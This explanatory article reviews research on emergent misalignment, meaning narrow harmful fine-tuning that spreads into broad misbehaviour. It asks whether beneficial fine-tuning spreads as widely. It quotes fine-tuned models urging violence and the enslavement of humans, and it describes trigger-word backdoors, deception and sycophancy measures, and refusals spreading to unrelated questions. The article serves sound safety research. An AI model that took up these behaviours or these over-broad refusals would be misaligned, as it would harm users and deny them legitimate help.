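# Whether beneficial narrow fine-tuning generalizes as broadly as harmful narrow fine-tuning

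## Harmful narrow fine-tuning and how its spread is measured

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually example requests paired with the answers a developer wants. Companies fine-tune to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Their customers often fine-tune it again for tasks such as drafting contracts or answering questions about one product. Fine-tuning is narrow when all the examples come from one domain or show one behaviour. Most people would expect narrow fine-tuning to change the trained behaviour and leave the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

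Since February 2025 there has been good evidence that this expectation can fail. A model fine-tuned only on harmful examples from one domain, such as computer code with security holes, may start giving harmful answers about marriage, money or the future of humanity. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour beyond the training domain "emergent misalignment". "Misaligned" means at odds with human values or with what the developer intended. "Emergent" follows machine learning usage, where the word describes behaviour that appears in large models but not small ones.

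Emergent alignment would be the opposite effect, in which narrow fine-tuning on good behaviour broadly improves a model's behaviour outside the training domain. Developers cannot write training examples for every situation an AI system will meet, so they depend on good behaviour spreading from the examples they do write. It therefore matters whether emergent alignment exists and whether it reaches as far as the harmful effect. The two effects are hard to compare because researchers designed most of the available tests to detect harm.

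### The insecure-code experiment

The finding comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a Nature article that builds on their February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for code and the assistant replies with only code, which contains a security vulnerability that the assistant doesn't mention. For example, one user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code copies the file and then opens its permissions to everyone on the machine. The team removed all mention of security from the requests, so nothing in the data labels the code as bad.

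On coding requests held back from training, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. In some, a user says they are bored, want to make money quickly, or have had enough of their husband. Others ask what the model would do as ruler of the world or whom it would invite to dinner. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It said that AIs should enslave humans, suggested hiring a hitman to kill the husband, and told the bored user to look for expired pills in the medicine cabinet. When fine-tuned, GPT-4.1, a later and stronger OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. The fine-tuned models also did worse than the comparison models on two existing benchmarks, one for repeating common falsehoods and one for breaking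 ethical norms in text-based games.

Betley and colleagues trained several comparison models to find out what in the data caused the broad misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a computer security class. A third set of models was "jailbroken", meaning trained to comply with harmful requests. These models complied when a user wanted something harmful, but they did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, but they volunteered harm to users who had not asked for anything harmful.

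The educational control is the most informative of these because the assistant's code is the same and only the user's request differs. The vulnerabilities and any vocabulary that comes with them therefore cannot be enough to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's perceived intent matters, because giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies something about the assistant that giving it to a security teacher does not. In the peer review file Nature published for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee questioned this inference and proposed that the educational requests may simply act as a strong, benign cue that overrides the generalization, without any perception of intent. The control experiment alone is consistent with both explanations.

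Betley and colleagues' secure-code control is also an experiment in beneficial narrow fine-tuning, since it trains the model on thousands of examples of careful work in a single domain. The eight questions could not have shown any benefit from this training, because GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was already 0% before it.

The team also applied a finer measure to the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They gave the model a good and a bad continuation (talk to the husband, or hire the hitman) and recorded the log probability it assigned to the bad one, which can keep falling long after bad answers have disappeared from ordinary samples. This value changed rapidly at first under both kinds of training. After about 40 training steps, it kept rising with insecure code but levelled off or fell with secure code. The secure-code result is at most a hint of improvement, because the value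 may have fallen from an early peak without ending below its starting point.

### An uneven effect

Most models in this literature give misaligned answers less than 20% of the time. After training on the same insecure code, GPT-4o-mini showed almost no emergent misalignment, and GPT-3.5 showed very little. Besides the eight main questions, Betley and colleagues used 48 questions they had fixed in advance, to check that the effect didn't depend on the questions they used while developing the datasets. Misalignment rates were lower on these 48, and the sceptical referee pointed out that they were around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The team responded with results for GPT-4.1, which were much higher.

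The training domain matters too. In the same exchange they listed the rates Chua and colleagues had found with other kinds of subtly harmful advice. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached 18% after bad medical advice, 14% after bad security advice and only 5% after bad legal advice. GPT-4.1's rates were between 40% and 51% for all three.

Even a single model's misalignment rate depends on the form of the prompt. When the team required answers in the form of Python code, the rate rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed aligned on the plain questions. The team also built a dataset of 14,927 number sequences, which GPT-4o produced under an instruction to be evil and misaligned. The training data omits that instruction but contains numbers like 666 and 911 unusually often. Fine-tuning on these sequences also caused misalignment, most strongly when the test question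 opened with a list of numbers and asked for a short comma-separated answer, as the training examples had. Number sequences that GPT-4o had produced without a system prompt, or under an instruction to be helpful, caused none or almost none. By tying the insecure code to a trigger word during training, the team could also produce a model that misbehaved only when that word was present.

"Broad" therefore means that the harm appears across subjects, even if the model does not behave badly everywhere. Betley and colleagues told the referee that the exact size of the effect is not that important, since it varies with the model and the prompt, and that their main contribution was to show that the effect exists. That is reasonable for an existence claim, since a model that sometimes tells users to kill themselves is a problem even at a rate of 2%. But comparing how broadly good and bad data generalize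 requires measuring the size of each effect.

### What the standard test registers

Reading thousands of free-form answers by hand is slow, so researchers use a judge model, a second language model that receives the question, the answer and a scoring instruction, and returns a number. The supplementary information to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes the full procedure. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. In a separate pass, it rates the answer's coherence on the same scale, with instructions to ignore whether the content is nice. Each score is an average of all the numbers the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, which is steadier than a single rating. The researchers discard answers with coherence below 50 and count the rest as misaligned if their alignment score is below 30.

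The coherence filter removes garbled answers, because fine-tuning can damage a model and a garbled answer may look harmful by accident. Base models, which have had pretraining but no assistant training, needed a stricter cutoff of 95. After training on insecure code, one base model would list harmless plans for its time as world ruler and include a command that deletes every file on a computer. The judge rated this as misaligned, but the team did not want to count it because it was the trained behaviour appearing in a new context.

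Because the misalignment rate counts only answers that score below 30, it stays the same when an answer falls from 95 to 40 or rises from 40 to 95. It therefore captures flagrant harm but not most of what a beneficial dataset could plausibly do, such as turning a careless answer into a thoughtful one.

### One rate, many profiles

A single rate also does not show which kinds of harm have increased. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EMERGE, a benchmark that replaces the eight questions with 3,202 test items, roughly 400 for each of eight behaviours. The behaviours are abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating invented facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each behaviour has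 its own scoring instructions, and two judge models from different families score every answer. The thresholds are still 50 for coherence and 30 for alignment.

The team fine-tuned each of eight open models on each of thirteen harmful datasets, giving 104 combinations. They used low-rank adapters, a method that needs little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is a scaled product of two thin matrices. EMERGE uses rank 32, so each thin matrix has 32 entries along its shorter side. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, the correction has about 1.6% as many adjustable numbers as the matrix itself.

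Before testing, the team removed every item whose subject matched the training data, so a model trained on bad code does not lose marks for writing malware. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its own starting point. If r is the share of answers that show a given bad behaviour, the shift is

shift = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before).

The denominator is the room for getting worse: the share of answers that did not show the bad behaviour before fine-tuning. For harmful training this is the headroom, meaning how far a model's behaviour can still move in the direction of training before the measure reaches its limit. A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means the worst possible outcome, and a negative number means that the model improved. Averaged over the thirteen datasets, the results look like this:

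| Model | Mean shift, all behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in coherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −0.230 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −0.111 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | −0.265 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | −0.142 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −0.167 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | −0.129 |
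| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The fine-tuning changed some models far more than others, and size does not explain the differences. This conflicts with the view of Betley and colleagues that the effect grows with scale, though their evidence comes mostly from comparisons within a model family and EMERGE mixes four families. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. This does not establish that recent models are immune, because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture in which the adapters reach the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, so the training may have been less able to change it. At the other end of the range, Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, and some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

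Domingues and colleagues also ran the original eight questions on all 104 fine-tuned models. The rate on these questions tracks the overall size of the shift fairly well, correlating at 0.84 with the average shift across behaviours, but it is much worse at indicating which behaviours shifted. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Averaged over the eight open models, fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, so someone who ran only the standard test would have reported no emergent misalignment.

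EMERGE uses only one training run for each combination, so its error bars leave out the variation between runs. It still relies on a model as the judge.

For twelve of the thirteen harmful datasets, the team also trained a matched control on the same questions with good answers, to check that the test prompts alone were not producing the effect. These controls also serve as twelve attempts at beneficial narrow fine-tuning, and the team reports that their average shift was near zero. Lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain this, because the models misbehaved in 46% to 70% of answers to the deception items before any fine-tuning. However, an average near zero can hide a gain in one behaviour offset by a loss in another. Good answers to ordinary questions are also probably close to what these models would have written anyway, which would leave little for the training to change.

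### What a like-for-like comparison needs

A fair comparison of harmful and beneficial fine-tuning needs good and bad answers to the same questions, in similar style and quantity. Otherwise, a difference in spread may come from the questions. The original experiment falls short because its secure-code dataset shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code dataset, according to Domingues and colleagues. Better data is now available, since 30 of the 41 harmful datasets they collected come with matched good answers.

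Pairing does not help much if the model starts near the top of the scale. Suppose a model answers 95 questions in 100 well. Harmful fine-tuning makes a fifth of its good answers bad, and beneficial fine-tuning makes a fifth of its bad answers good, so the two are equally strong in proportion. The table compares this model with one that starts with 50 good answers in 100.

| Good answers at the start | After harmful fine-tuning | After beneficial fine-tuning |
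|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 76 (a loss of 19) | 96 (a gain of 1) |
| 50 of 100 | 40 (a loss of 10) | 60 (a gain of 10) |

In the first row, the whole difference between the 19-point loss from harmful training and the one-point gain from beneficial training comes from the starting point, because even perfect beneficial training could add only five points. The small gain is also harder to detect. If answers are independent, about 25 from each model are enough to put the loss two standard errors away from zero, while the gain needs about 3,400. A study with a few hundred answers would therefore report a large harmful effect and no beneficial one.

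Dividing by headroom corrects this only if the headroom matches the direction of the change, and the EMERGE formula always divides by the room for getting worse. Applied to the first row, it gives a shift of 0.20 for the harmful training and −0.01 for the beneficial training. For a model that misbehaves 5% of the time, the result can fall only to −0.05 if the model improves, but can rise to 1 if it gets worse. The formula is sensible for measuring harm, which was Domingues and colleagues' aim. A two-way comparison would divide losses by the share of good answers and gains by the share of bad ones, and report the raw changes too. It would also use the judge's average score, or a probability such as the one Betley and colleagues tracked in Qwen, so that changes above the threshold of 30 count in both directions.

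Rescaling still assumes that the last five bad answers are no harder to fix than the average good answer is to spoil. They may well be harder, because earlier safety training failed to fix them. Behaviours that start near the middle of the scale avoid most of this problem. Among the EMERGE behaviours, the deception items come closest to the middle, with starting rates of 46% to 70%.

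## How a narrow update reaches unrelated prompts

A model uses the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to answer questions about code and about marriage. Fine-tuning on code can therefore change its answers about marriage. A short calculation gives the approximate size and direction of that change for a single training step. The calculation is the same for harmful and good examples, but it also shows why their effects can differ greatly in size when the model already behaves well.

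### One training step

Suppose each prompt has just two possible answers, one good and one bad. Let x be a prompt in the training data, x′ a prompt that the training data does not contain, and p(x) the probability that the model gives the good answer to x. The log-odds of a good answer are

f(x) = ln[p(x) / (1 − p(x))].

They are 0 when the two answers are equally likely, and they rise without limit as the good answer becomes certain.

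Training lowers a loss L, which for language models is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the training answer. Let θ be the list of the model's weights. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast f(x) rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so by the chain rule one step on x changes them by

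Δθ = −η · L′(f(x)) · ∇f(x).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and L′(f(x)) is the derivative of the loss with respect to f(x). The effect on the unseen prompt is approximately the inner product of this change with the gradient at x′:

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩ · L′(f(x)).

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when weight changes that improve the answer at x also improve the answer at x′. It is near zero when the two answers depend on unrelated weights, and negative when improving one answer worsens the other.

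The last factor, L′(f(x)), depends on the training answer. With the usual loss, it equals p(x) if the answer is bad and −(1 − p(x)) if the answer is good.

This is the two-answer case of a decomposition that Ren and Sutherland published in 2024. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) states the decomposition for a full vocabulary of possible next words. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the inner product as the similarity of two examples in the model's gradient space, and the loss factor as the source of the push's energy and direction.

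The inner product is the same whether the training answer is good or bad, so if a harmful example at x lowers the log-odds at x′, a good example at x must raise them. Any first-order difference in strength between the two effects comes from the loss factor.

### Why the starting point matters

The numbers in this illustration are invented, apart from the weights, which follow from the formula.

| Chance of a good answer at x | Weight of a bad example | Weight of a good example | Stronger push |
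|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Bad, 19 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Good, 9 to 1 |

Suppose that, in the first row, the model also has a 95% chance of a good answer at x′ and that η times the inner product is 0.1. One bad example lowers the log-odds of a good answer at x′ by 0.095, which reduces the chance from 95% to about 94.5%. One good example raises the log-odds by 0.005, which increases the chance to about 95.02%. The two prompts are equally connected in both cases, but the good example has a smaller effect because the model was already likely to give the good answer it trains on.

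The weight depends on the model's behaviour at the training prompt, while headroom on a test depends on its behaviour at the test prompt, so either can be large when the other is small. This may be why the matched controls that Domingues and colleagues trained barely shifted on average, despite having room to improve on deception. The answers they were trained on probably provided only a weak training signal.

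When both prompts start from the same probability, dividing each change by its own headroom (the share of answers that could still change in that direction) again removes the difference. Here, training on the bad example turns about 0.5% of the good answers bad, and training on the good example turns about 0.5% of the bad answers good. If a gap between harmful and beneficial training remained after this correction, the starting point alone could not explain it.

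The weight on each update also changes during training. It shrinks in good training as the model approaches certainty, but stays large in harmful training on a well-behaved model until much of the behaviour has changed. If the inner products stay fixed and the model trains repeatedly on x, though, the total change in log-odds at x′ is a constant multiple of the total change at x, in either direction. Researchers could therefore divide the change on unrelated prompts by the change on the trained task, both in log-odds, and compare this ratio for good and bad training. Equal ratios would mean that good behaviour spreads as much as bad for the same change on the trained task, even if its raw effect is much smaller.

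### Where the approximation gives out

Real answers contain many tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a fuller version of the inner product that sums a term for every pair of tokens, one from the training text and one from the test text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* simplifies the problem by considering only the answer's first token. The two-answer version also ignores everything about an answer except its goodness. A good training answer may be much shorter or more formal than the model's own, in which case training on it strongly affects the model's style, even though its push towards goodness has a weight of only 0.05.

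The formula also treats f as a straight line along each step. *When Thoughts Become Memory* gives the exact remainder, which depends on curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate η. Over T steps, the total error is at most (βη²/2) times the sum of the squared gradient lengths, where β is an upper limit on the curvature. The error from one small step may be negligible, but the errors from thousands of steps can add up to a large total.

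Training changes the gradients too, but their inner products stay nearly fixed in very wide networks trained with small learning rates, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains. It adds that Ren and Sutherland checked a weaker assumption for language models, that one example's relative influence on others stays roughly stable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which such calculations described fine-tuning accurately, as long as the model's internal features stay fixed. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also relies on a first-order approximation in its theory of how alignment changes. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to a short fine-tuning run, but less so to a run that reorganises the model's behaviour.

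The choice of optimizer matters most for the 19-to-1 ratio. Developers commonly fine-tune with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a dataset of uniformly small gradients can still produce steps of ordinary size. The ratio should stay closest to 19 to 1 when good and bad examples share a training batch, and it may shrink considerably when each kind is used in a separate run.

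The formula also leaves the inner product unknown, so it doesn't explain why the gradient for a coding request should resemble the gradient for a question about a husband. Researchers who have proposed explanations differ mainly in what they think the two prompts share.

### Characters learned in pretraining

The most developed explanation is that a model answers unrelated prompts as the same persona, so fine-tuning that changes the persona in one domain also changes its answers in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question they wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the correct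 answers did not. The results were similar for a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm.

To find what had changed inside the model, the team then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and people can often interpret it by reading the texts in which it is most active. The autoencoder had learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions rose most after harmful fine-tuning. They steered the original model by adding each feature's direction to its activity, and kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

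The strongest of the ten features is the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the set from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm and satire.

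Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters, or personas, in pretraining. Fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this lowers the loss by making the training answers more likely. Those characters also have opinions about money, power and other people, so the model's behaviour on those subjects changes too. In terms of the formula, a character that influences both car advice and money advice gives the two gradients a common component.

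A reinforcement learning experiment, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, supports this account. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before answering, for incorrect advice or insecure code also made it broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the model already contained. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

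The features produce different kinds of misbehaviour, though. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while the sarcasm and satire feature could cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of behaviour matched that of any single feature. This fits Domingues and colleagues' finding that models with similar overall misalignment rates had different behaviour profiles.

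*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, gives a more general explanation that doesn't require a character. Because a model's features have overlapping directions, strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their similarity. On this view, good training would spread as widely as bad training if a model's good features lie as close together as its bad ones, which researchers could measure for each model.

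The persona account predicts that good training will also spread when the examples strengthen a better character than the one the model already plays. If an assistant already gives sound advice, training it on more should do little to change its character. Wang and colleagues' list of ten features can't show whether good training strengthens a corresponding good character, because they selected features whose activation rose after harmful training. They repaired a misaligned model with a small set of good examples, but that may only have restored the assistant's previous character.

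### What an example reveals about the assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate diverse characters in pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their proposal covers ordinary assistants as well as models fine-tuned to behave badly. If they are right, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Insecure code would then be weaker evidence of malice when a security teacher has asked for it.

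Treating examples as evidence adds a second possible asymmetry to the one in the formula, because a wrong answer can be stronger evidence than a correct one. Suppose a careful assistant answers car questions correctly 99% of the time, and a malicious one does so 60% of the time because it often benefits from appearing helpful. A correct answer then favours the careful assistant by 1.65 to 1 (0.99/0.60), while a wrong answer favours the malicious one by 40 to 1 (0.40/0.01). It would take between seven and eight correct answers to offset one wrong answer.

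Under the formula, good examples give the stronger push if the model starts out behaving badly, but this difference in evidence remains. The difference suggests that good training will generalize more broadly if a bad or indifferent character would be unlikely to produce the examples. Thousands of lines of competent code are poor evidence of kindness, since unkind people write competent code too. Admitting a serious mistake that nobody else had noticed would be better evidence.

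Fine-tuning can select a good character only if the model has learned one. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding positive AI archetypes to the training data. In *The persona selection model*, a forum copy of their post, they write that they are unsure how complete their account is. As it stands, the account predicts that beneficial generalization should exist, but not how large the effect will be.

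### Why training favours the general solution

Shared characters explain how a model could become generally bad, but a model trained on bad medical advice could also learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared these outcomes in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model generally bad. To keep the bad behavior within the training domain, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside it, based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

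The general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one, and random disturbances to the learned change damaged it less. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining-like text. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on the same linear representation of misalignment. This representation is a single direction in the model's internal activity, and the researchers could use it to control the misaligned behaviour.

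One plausible reason that fine-tuning on bad medical answers affects unrelated prompts is that a narrow solution has to learn an extra condition, which is whether a question is medical. Whenever the model is unsure of this, it gives the bad training answer a lower probability. A model that answers every question badly doesn't need to make the distinction, so it avoids this reduction. The same reasoning applies to good answers, so a model that lacked some good quality might also learn it more easily for all questions than for medical questions alone.

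In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size over the course of training, made the outcome less harmful. No schedule gave clearly better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with training strongly favoring the general solution, although changing the schedule explores only a small part of what a model could learn.

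Soligo and colleagues compared two harmful solutions. No published study appears to have measured a stable general solution from beneficial training, and a standard assistant would be a poor model to test. If a model already gives good answers in every domain, it fits a set of good medical answers about as well unchanged as it would after any change, so the data cannot distinguish general goodness from medical goodness. A proper test would start with a model that lacks the desired quality in many domains. Researchers could then train that quality in one domain, with and without a penalty on changes elsewhere, and compare the solutions' loss and resistance to disturbance, as Soligo and colleagues did.

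### Similar prompts and similar formats

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the subject and format of a prompt strongly affect how a model answers after harmful fine-tuning. They should matter little if the training activated a single general character. The team took 822 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured each one's distance from the centre of the training prompts in the model's internal activity before harmful fine-tuning. After the fine-tuning, they scored how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training prompts tended to draw more evil answers. The correlation was close to zero before harmful training.

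The one-step formula would predict this. For weights in a model's final linear layer, the gradient of the output is the activity that reaches the layer, so prompts with similar activity also have similar gradients. The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and they reported the best-performing layer. In the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gave the model more ways to answer badly.

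The team then rewrote the training data in a different format while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also tested for the shared direction in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model. The directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The medical and insecure-code directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

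The convergence that Soligo and colleagues observed may therefore hold only among harmful datasets of similar format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment and finds that seemingly minor properties of the training data can change the results.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a persona change. When they instead used a system prompt to tell models to be evil, distance to the training data no longer consistently predicted evilness. The correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma-3-27B. This is good evidence that the models don't switch completely to an evil character, but weaker evidence that personas play no role. An instruction to be evil is present in every prompt, whereas a character learned from examples might appear mainly in situations like those examples.

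Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three prompt domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each of the twelve combinations and tested it on all the others. Misalignment spread more evenly across domains than across tasks. The effects of training on bad medical advice carried over readily to finance. Training on bad advice also affected tutoring, where the response can also tell the user what to do, but it affected summaries and critiques less.

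The same team built an artificial language in which they controlled every domain and task, and trained a small model on it from scratch. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled "misaligned". Fine-tuning the model to give the "misaligned" answer on a task spread that answer more widely when the model had learned the task well. The formula partly explains this, because a contrary example produces a larger update in a more confident model, but the comparison covers only six tasks. The spread also shows that a narrow change can generalize without moral content or a villainous persona learned in pretraining.

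If these findings also hold for good training, improvement should spread more to requests of the same form than to requests on the same topic. Training on good medical advice, for example, should improve financial advice more than medical summaries. Li and colleagues tested only harmful training. Askin and colleagues found that the choice of task made little difference when restoring alignment in misaligned models, but those models had been well aligned shortly before.

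### Template text as a carrier

Prompts on unrelated subjects can also share exact text. A chat application wraps each user message in a template. Before the message, the template typically places a default system message and a marker for the start of the user's turn, and after it, markers for the assistant's reply. Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* that fine-tuning attaches the trained behaviour to this constant text, which then triggers it in prompts on every other subject.

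Researchers trained models to give incorrect financial advice and then made small changes to the test prompts. Before the changes, Qwen-2.5-7B had an alignment score of 39.7 out of 100 on general questions. Replacing ten tokens in the text before the user's message with similar ones raised the average score to 73.2, while the same kind of change to the message itself gave a score of 36.7. When random words replaced the user's question, a Llama model's answers were still misaligned on average.

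A more direct test left the prompt intact. When a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, and later tokens draw on them. Zhao and colleagues replaced only the fine-tuned model's stored results for the opening template text with those from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B's score on general questions rose from 40.8 to 90.4. Qwen3-8B did not benefit in this way from replacing the opening text, but it did from replacing the template text after the user's message. When the team removed the opening text from training altogether, the behaviour could still spread and appeared to shift to the later text. The behaviour therefore spreads through different parts of the template in different models, and if one part is blocked, it may still spread through another.

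If the hypothesis is right, good behaviour should spread as easily as bad, because the template is unrelated to the content of the answers. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for this from behaviours that are not harmful in themselves. They trained models to decline legal questions, to call a search tool for medical questions and to refuse financial questions. The trained behaviour then appeared on 68%, 52% and 91% of unrelated questions respectively. Before training, the models presumably rarely refused ordinary financial questions, so those training examples could produce nearly the largest possible updates.

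The 91% figure is strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning need not be harmful to spread broadly. It does not show emergent alignment, which would require the financial refusals to produce a different benefit, such as greater honesty. Here refusal itself spread, and a model that refuses almost everything is less useful. A narrower solution was also possible. When Zhao and colleagues penalised changes to the template's stored results during training, refusals of unrelated questions fell to 47%, while the model still refused every financial question in the test.

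The template and persona accounts are compatible. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias carried by the template may correspond to a persona. In that case, the template account describes where the model stores the change, and the persona account describes what the change is. The same reliance on shared features may explain why models in *Conditional misalignment* that seemed repaired on standard questions misbehaved again when the prompts resembled the training context.

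Harmful behaviour may also spread partly through forgetting, since new training of any kind can overwrite what a model learned in earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. They found broad misalignment whether they used the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers, though more with the downvoted ones. To the extent that forgetting is responsible, good examples could also lower f(x′), and the effects of good and harmful training would not be equal and opposite.

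### Tracing the gradients

The inner product in the formula can be measured, at least approximately. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of training examples with those of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the last four blocks of the network and compressed each gradient heavily.

One comparison used 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples and two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. Each model answered general questions, and its clearly misaligned answers served as targets. Each coding example's score was the average similarity between its gradient and the targets' gradients. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one with probability 0.604 in the Qwen model and 0.865 in the Mistral model, compared with 0.5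 by chance.

The Mistral result shows that training on insecure code and on harmful life advice can change a model's weights in similar directions, though the two share almost no words. The Qwen result is much weaker. Both figures come from models that were already misaligned, whereas the formula requires the gradients at the start of training. Harmful fine-tuning may itself have made the two kinds of gradient similar, so the figures cannot establish that the similarity caused the misalignment to spread.

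Reddy and colleagues provide more practical evidence from Tulu 3, a large public fine-tuning dataset. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most aligned with those of unsafe answers and trained several models on the rest. The success rate of an automated jailbreak attack fell by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset. This makes it more likely that gradient similarity identifies examples that affect safety.

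The formula is symmetric in sign, so beneficial training examples with the right gradients should raise the chance of good answers to unrelated questions. The main experiments by Reddy and colleagues trace only the harmful direction. An equivalent test of the beneficial direction would start with an ordinary model that has had no harmful fine-tuning, use good answers to difficult general questions as the targets, and check whether training on the best-scoring examples improves those answers.

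## Experiments that train good behaviour in one domain and test others

Emergent alignment should be easiest to detect in a model that starts out behaving badly, because good examples then produce large updates and the test scores have plenty of room to improve. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such a model by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model with no assistant training, on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. The resulting helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the requests they used from HarmBench, a benchmark of requests for things like malware, dangerous chemicals and propaganda.

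### Safety examples from a single category

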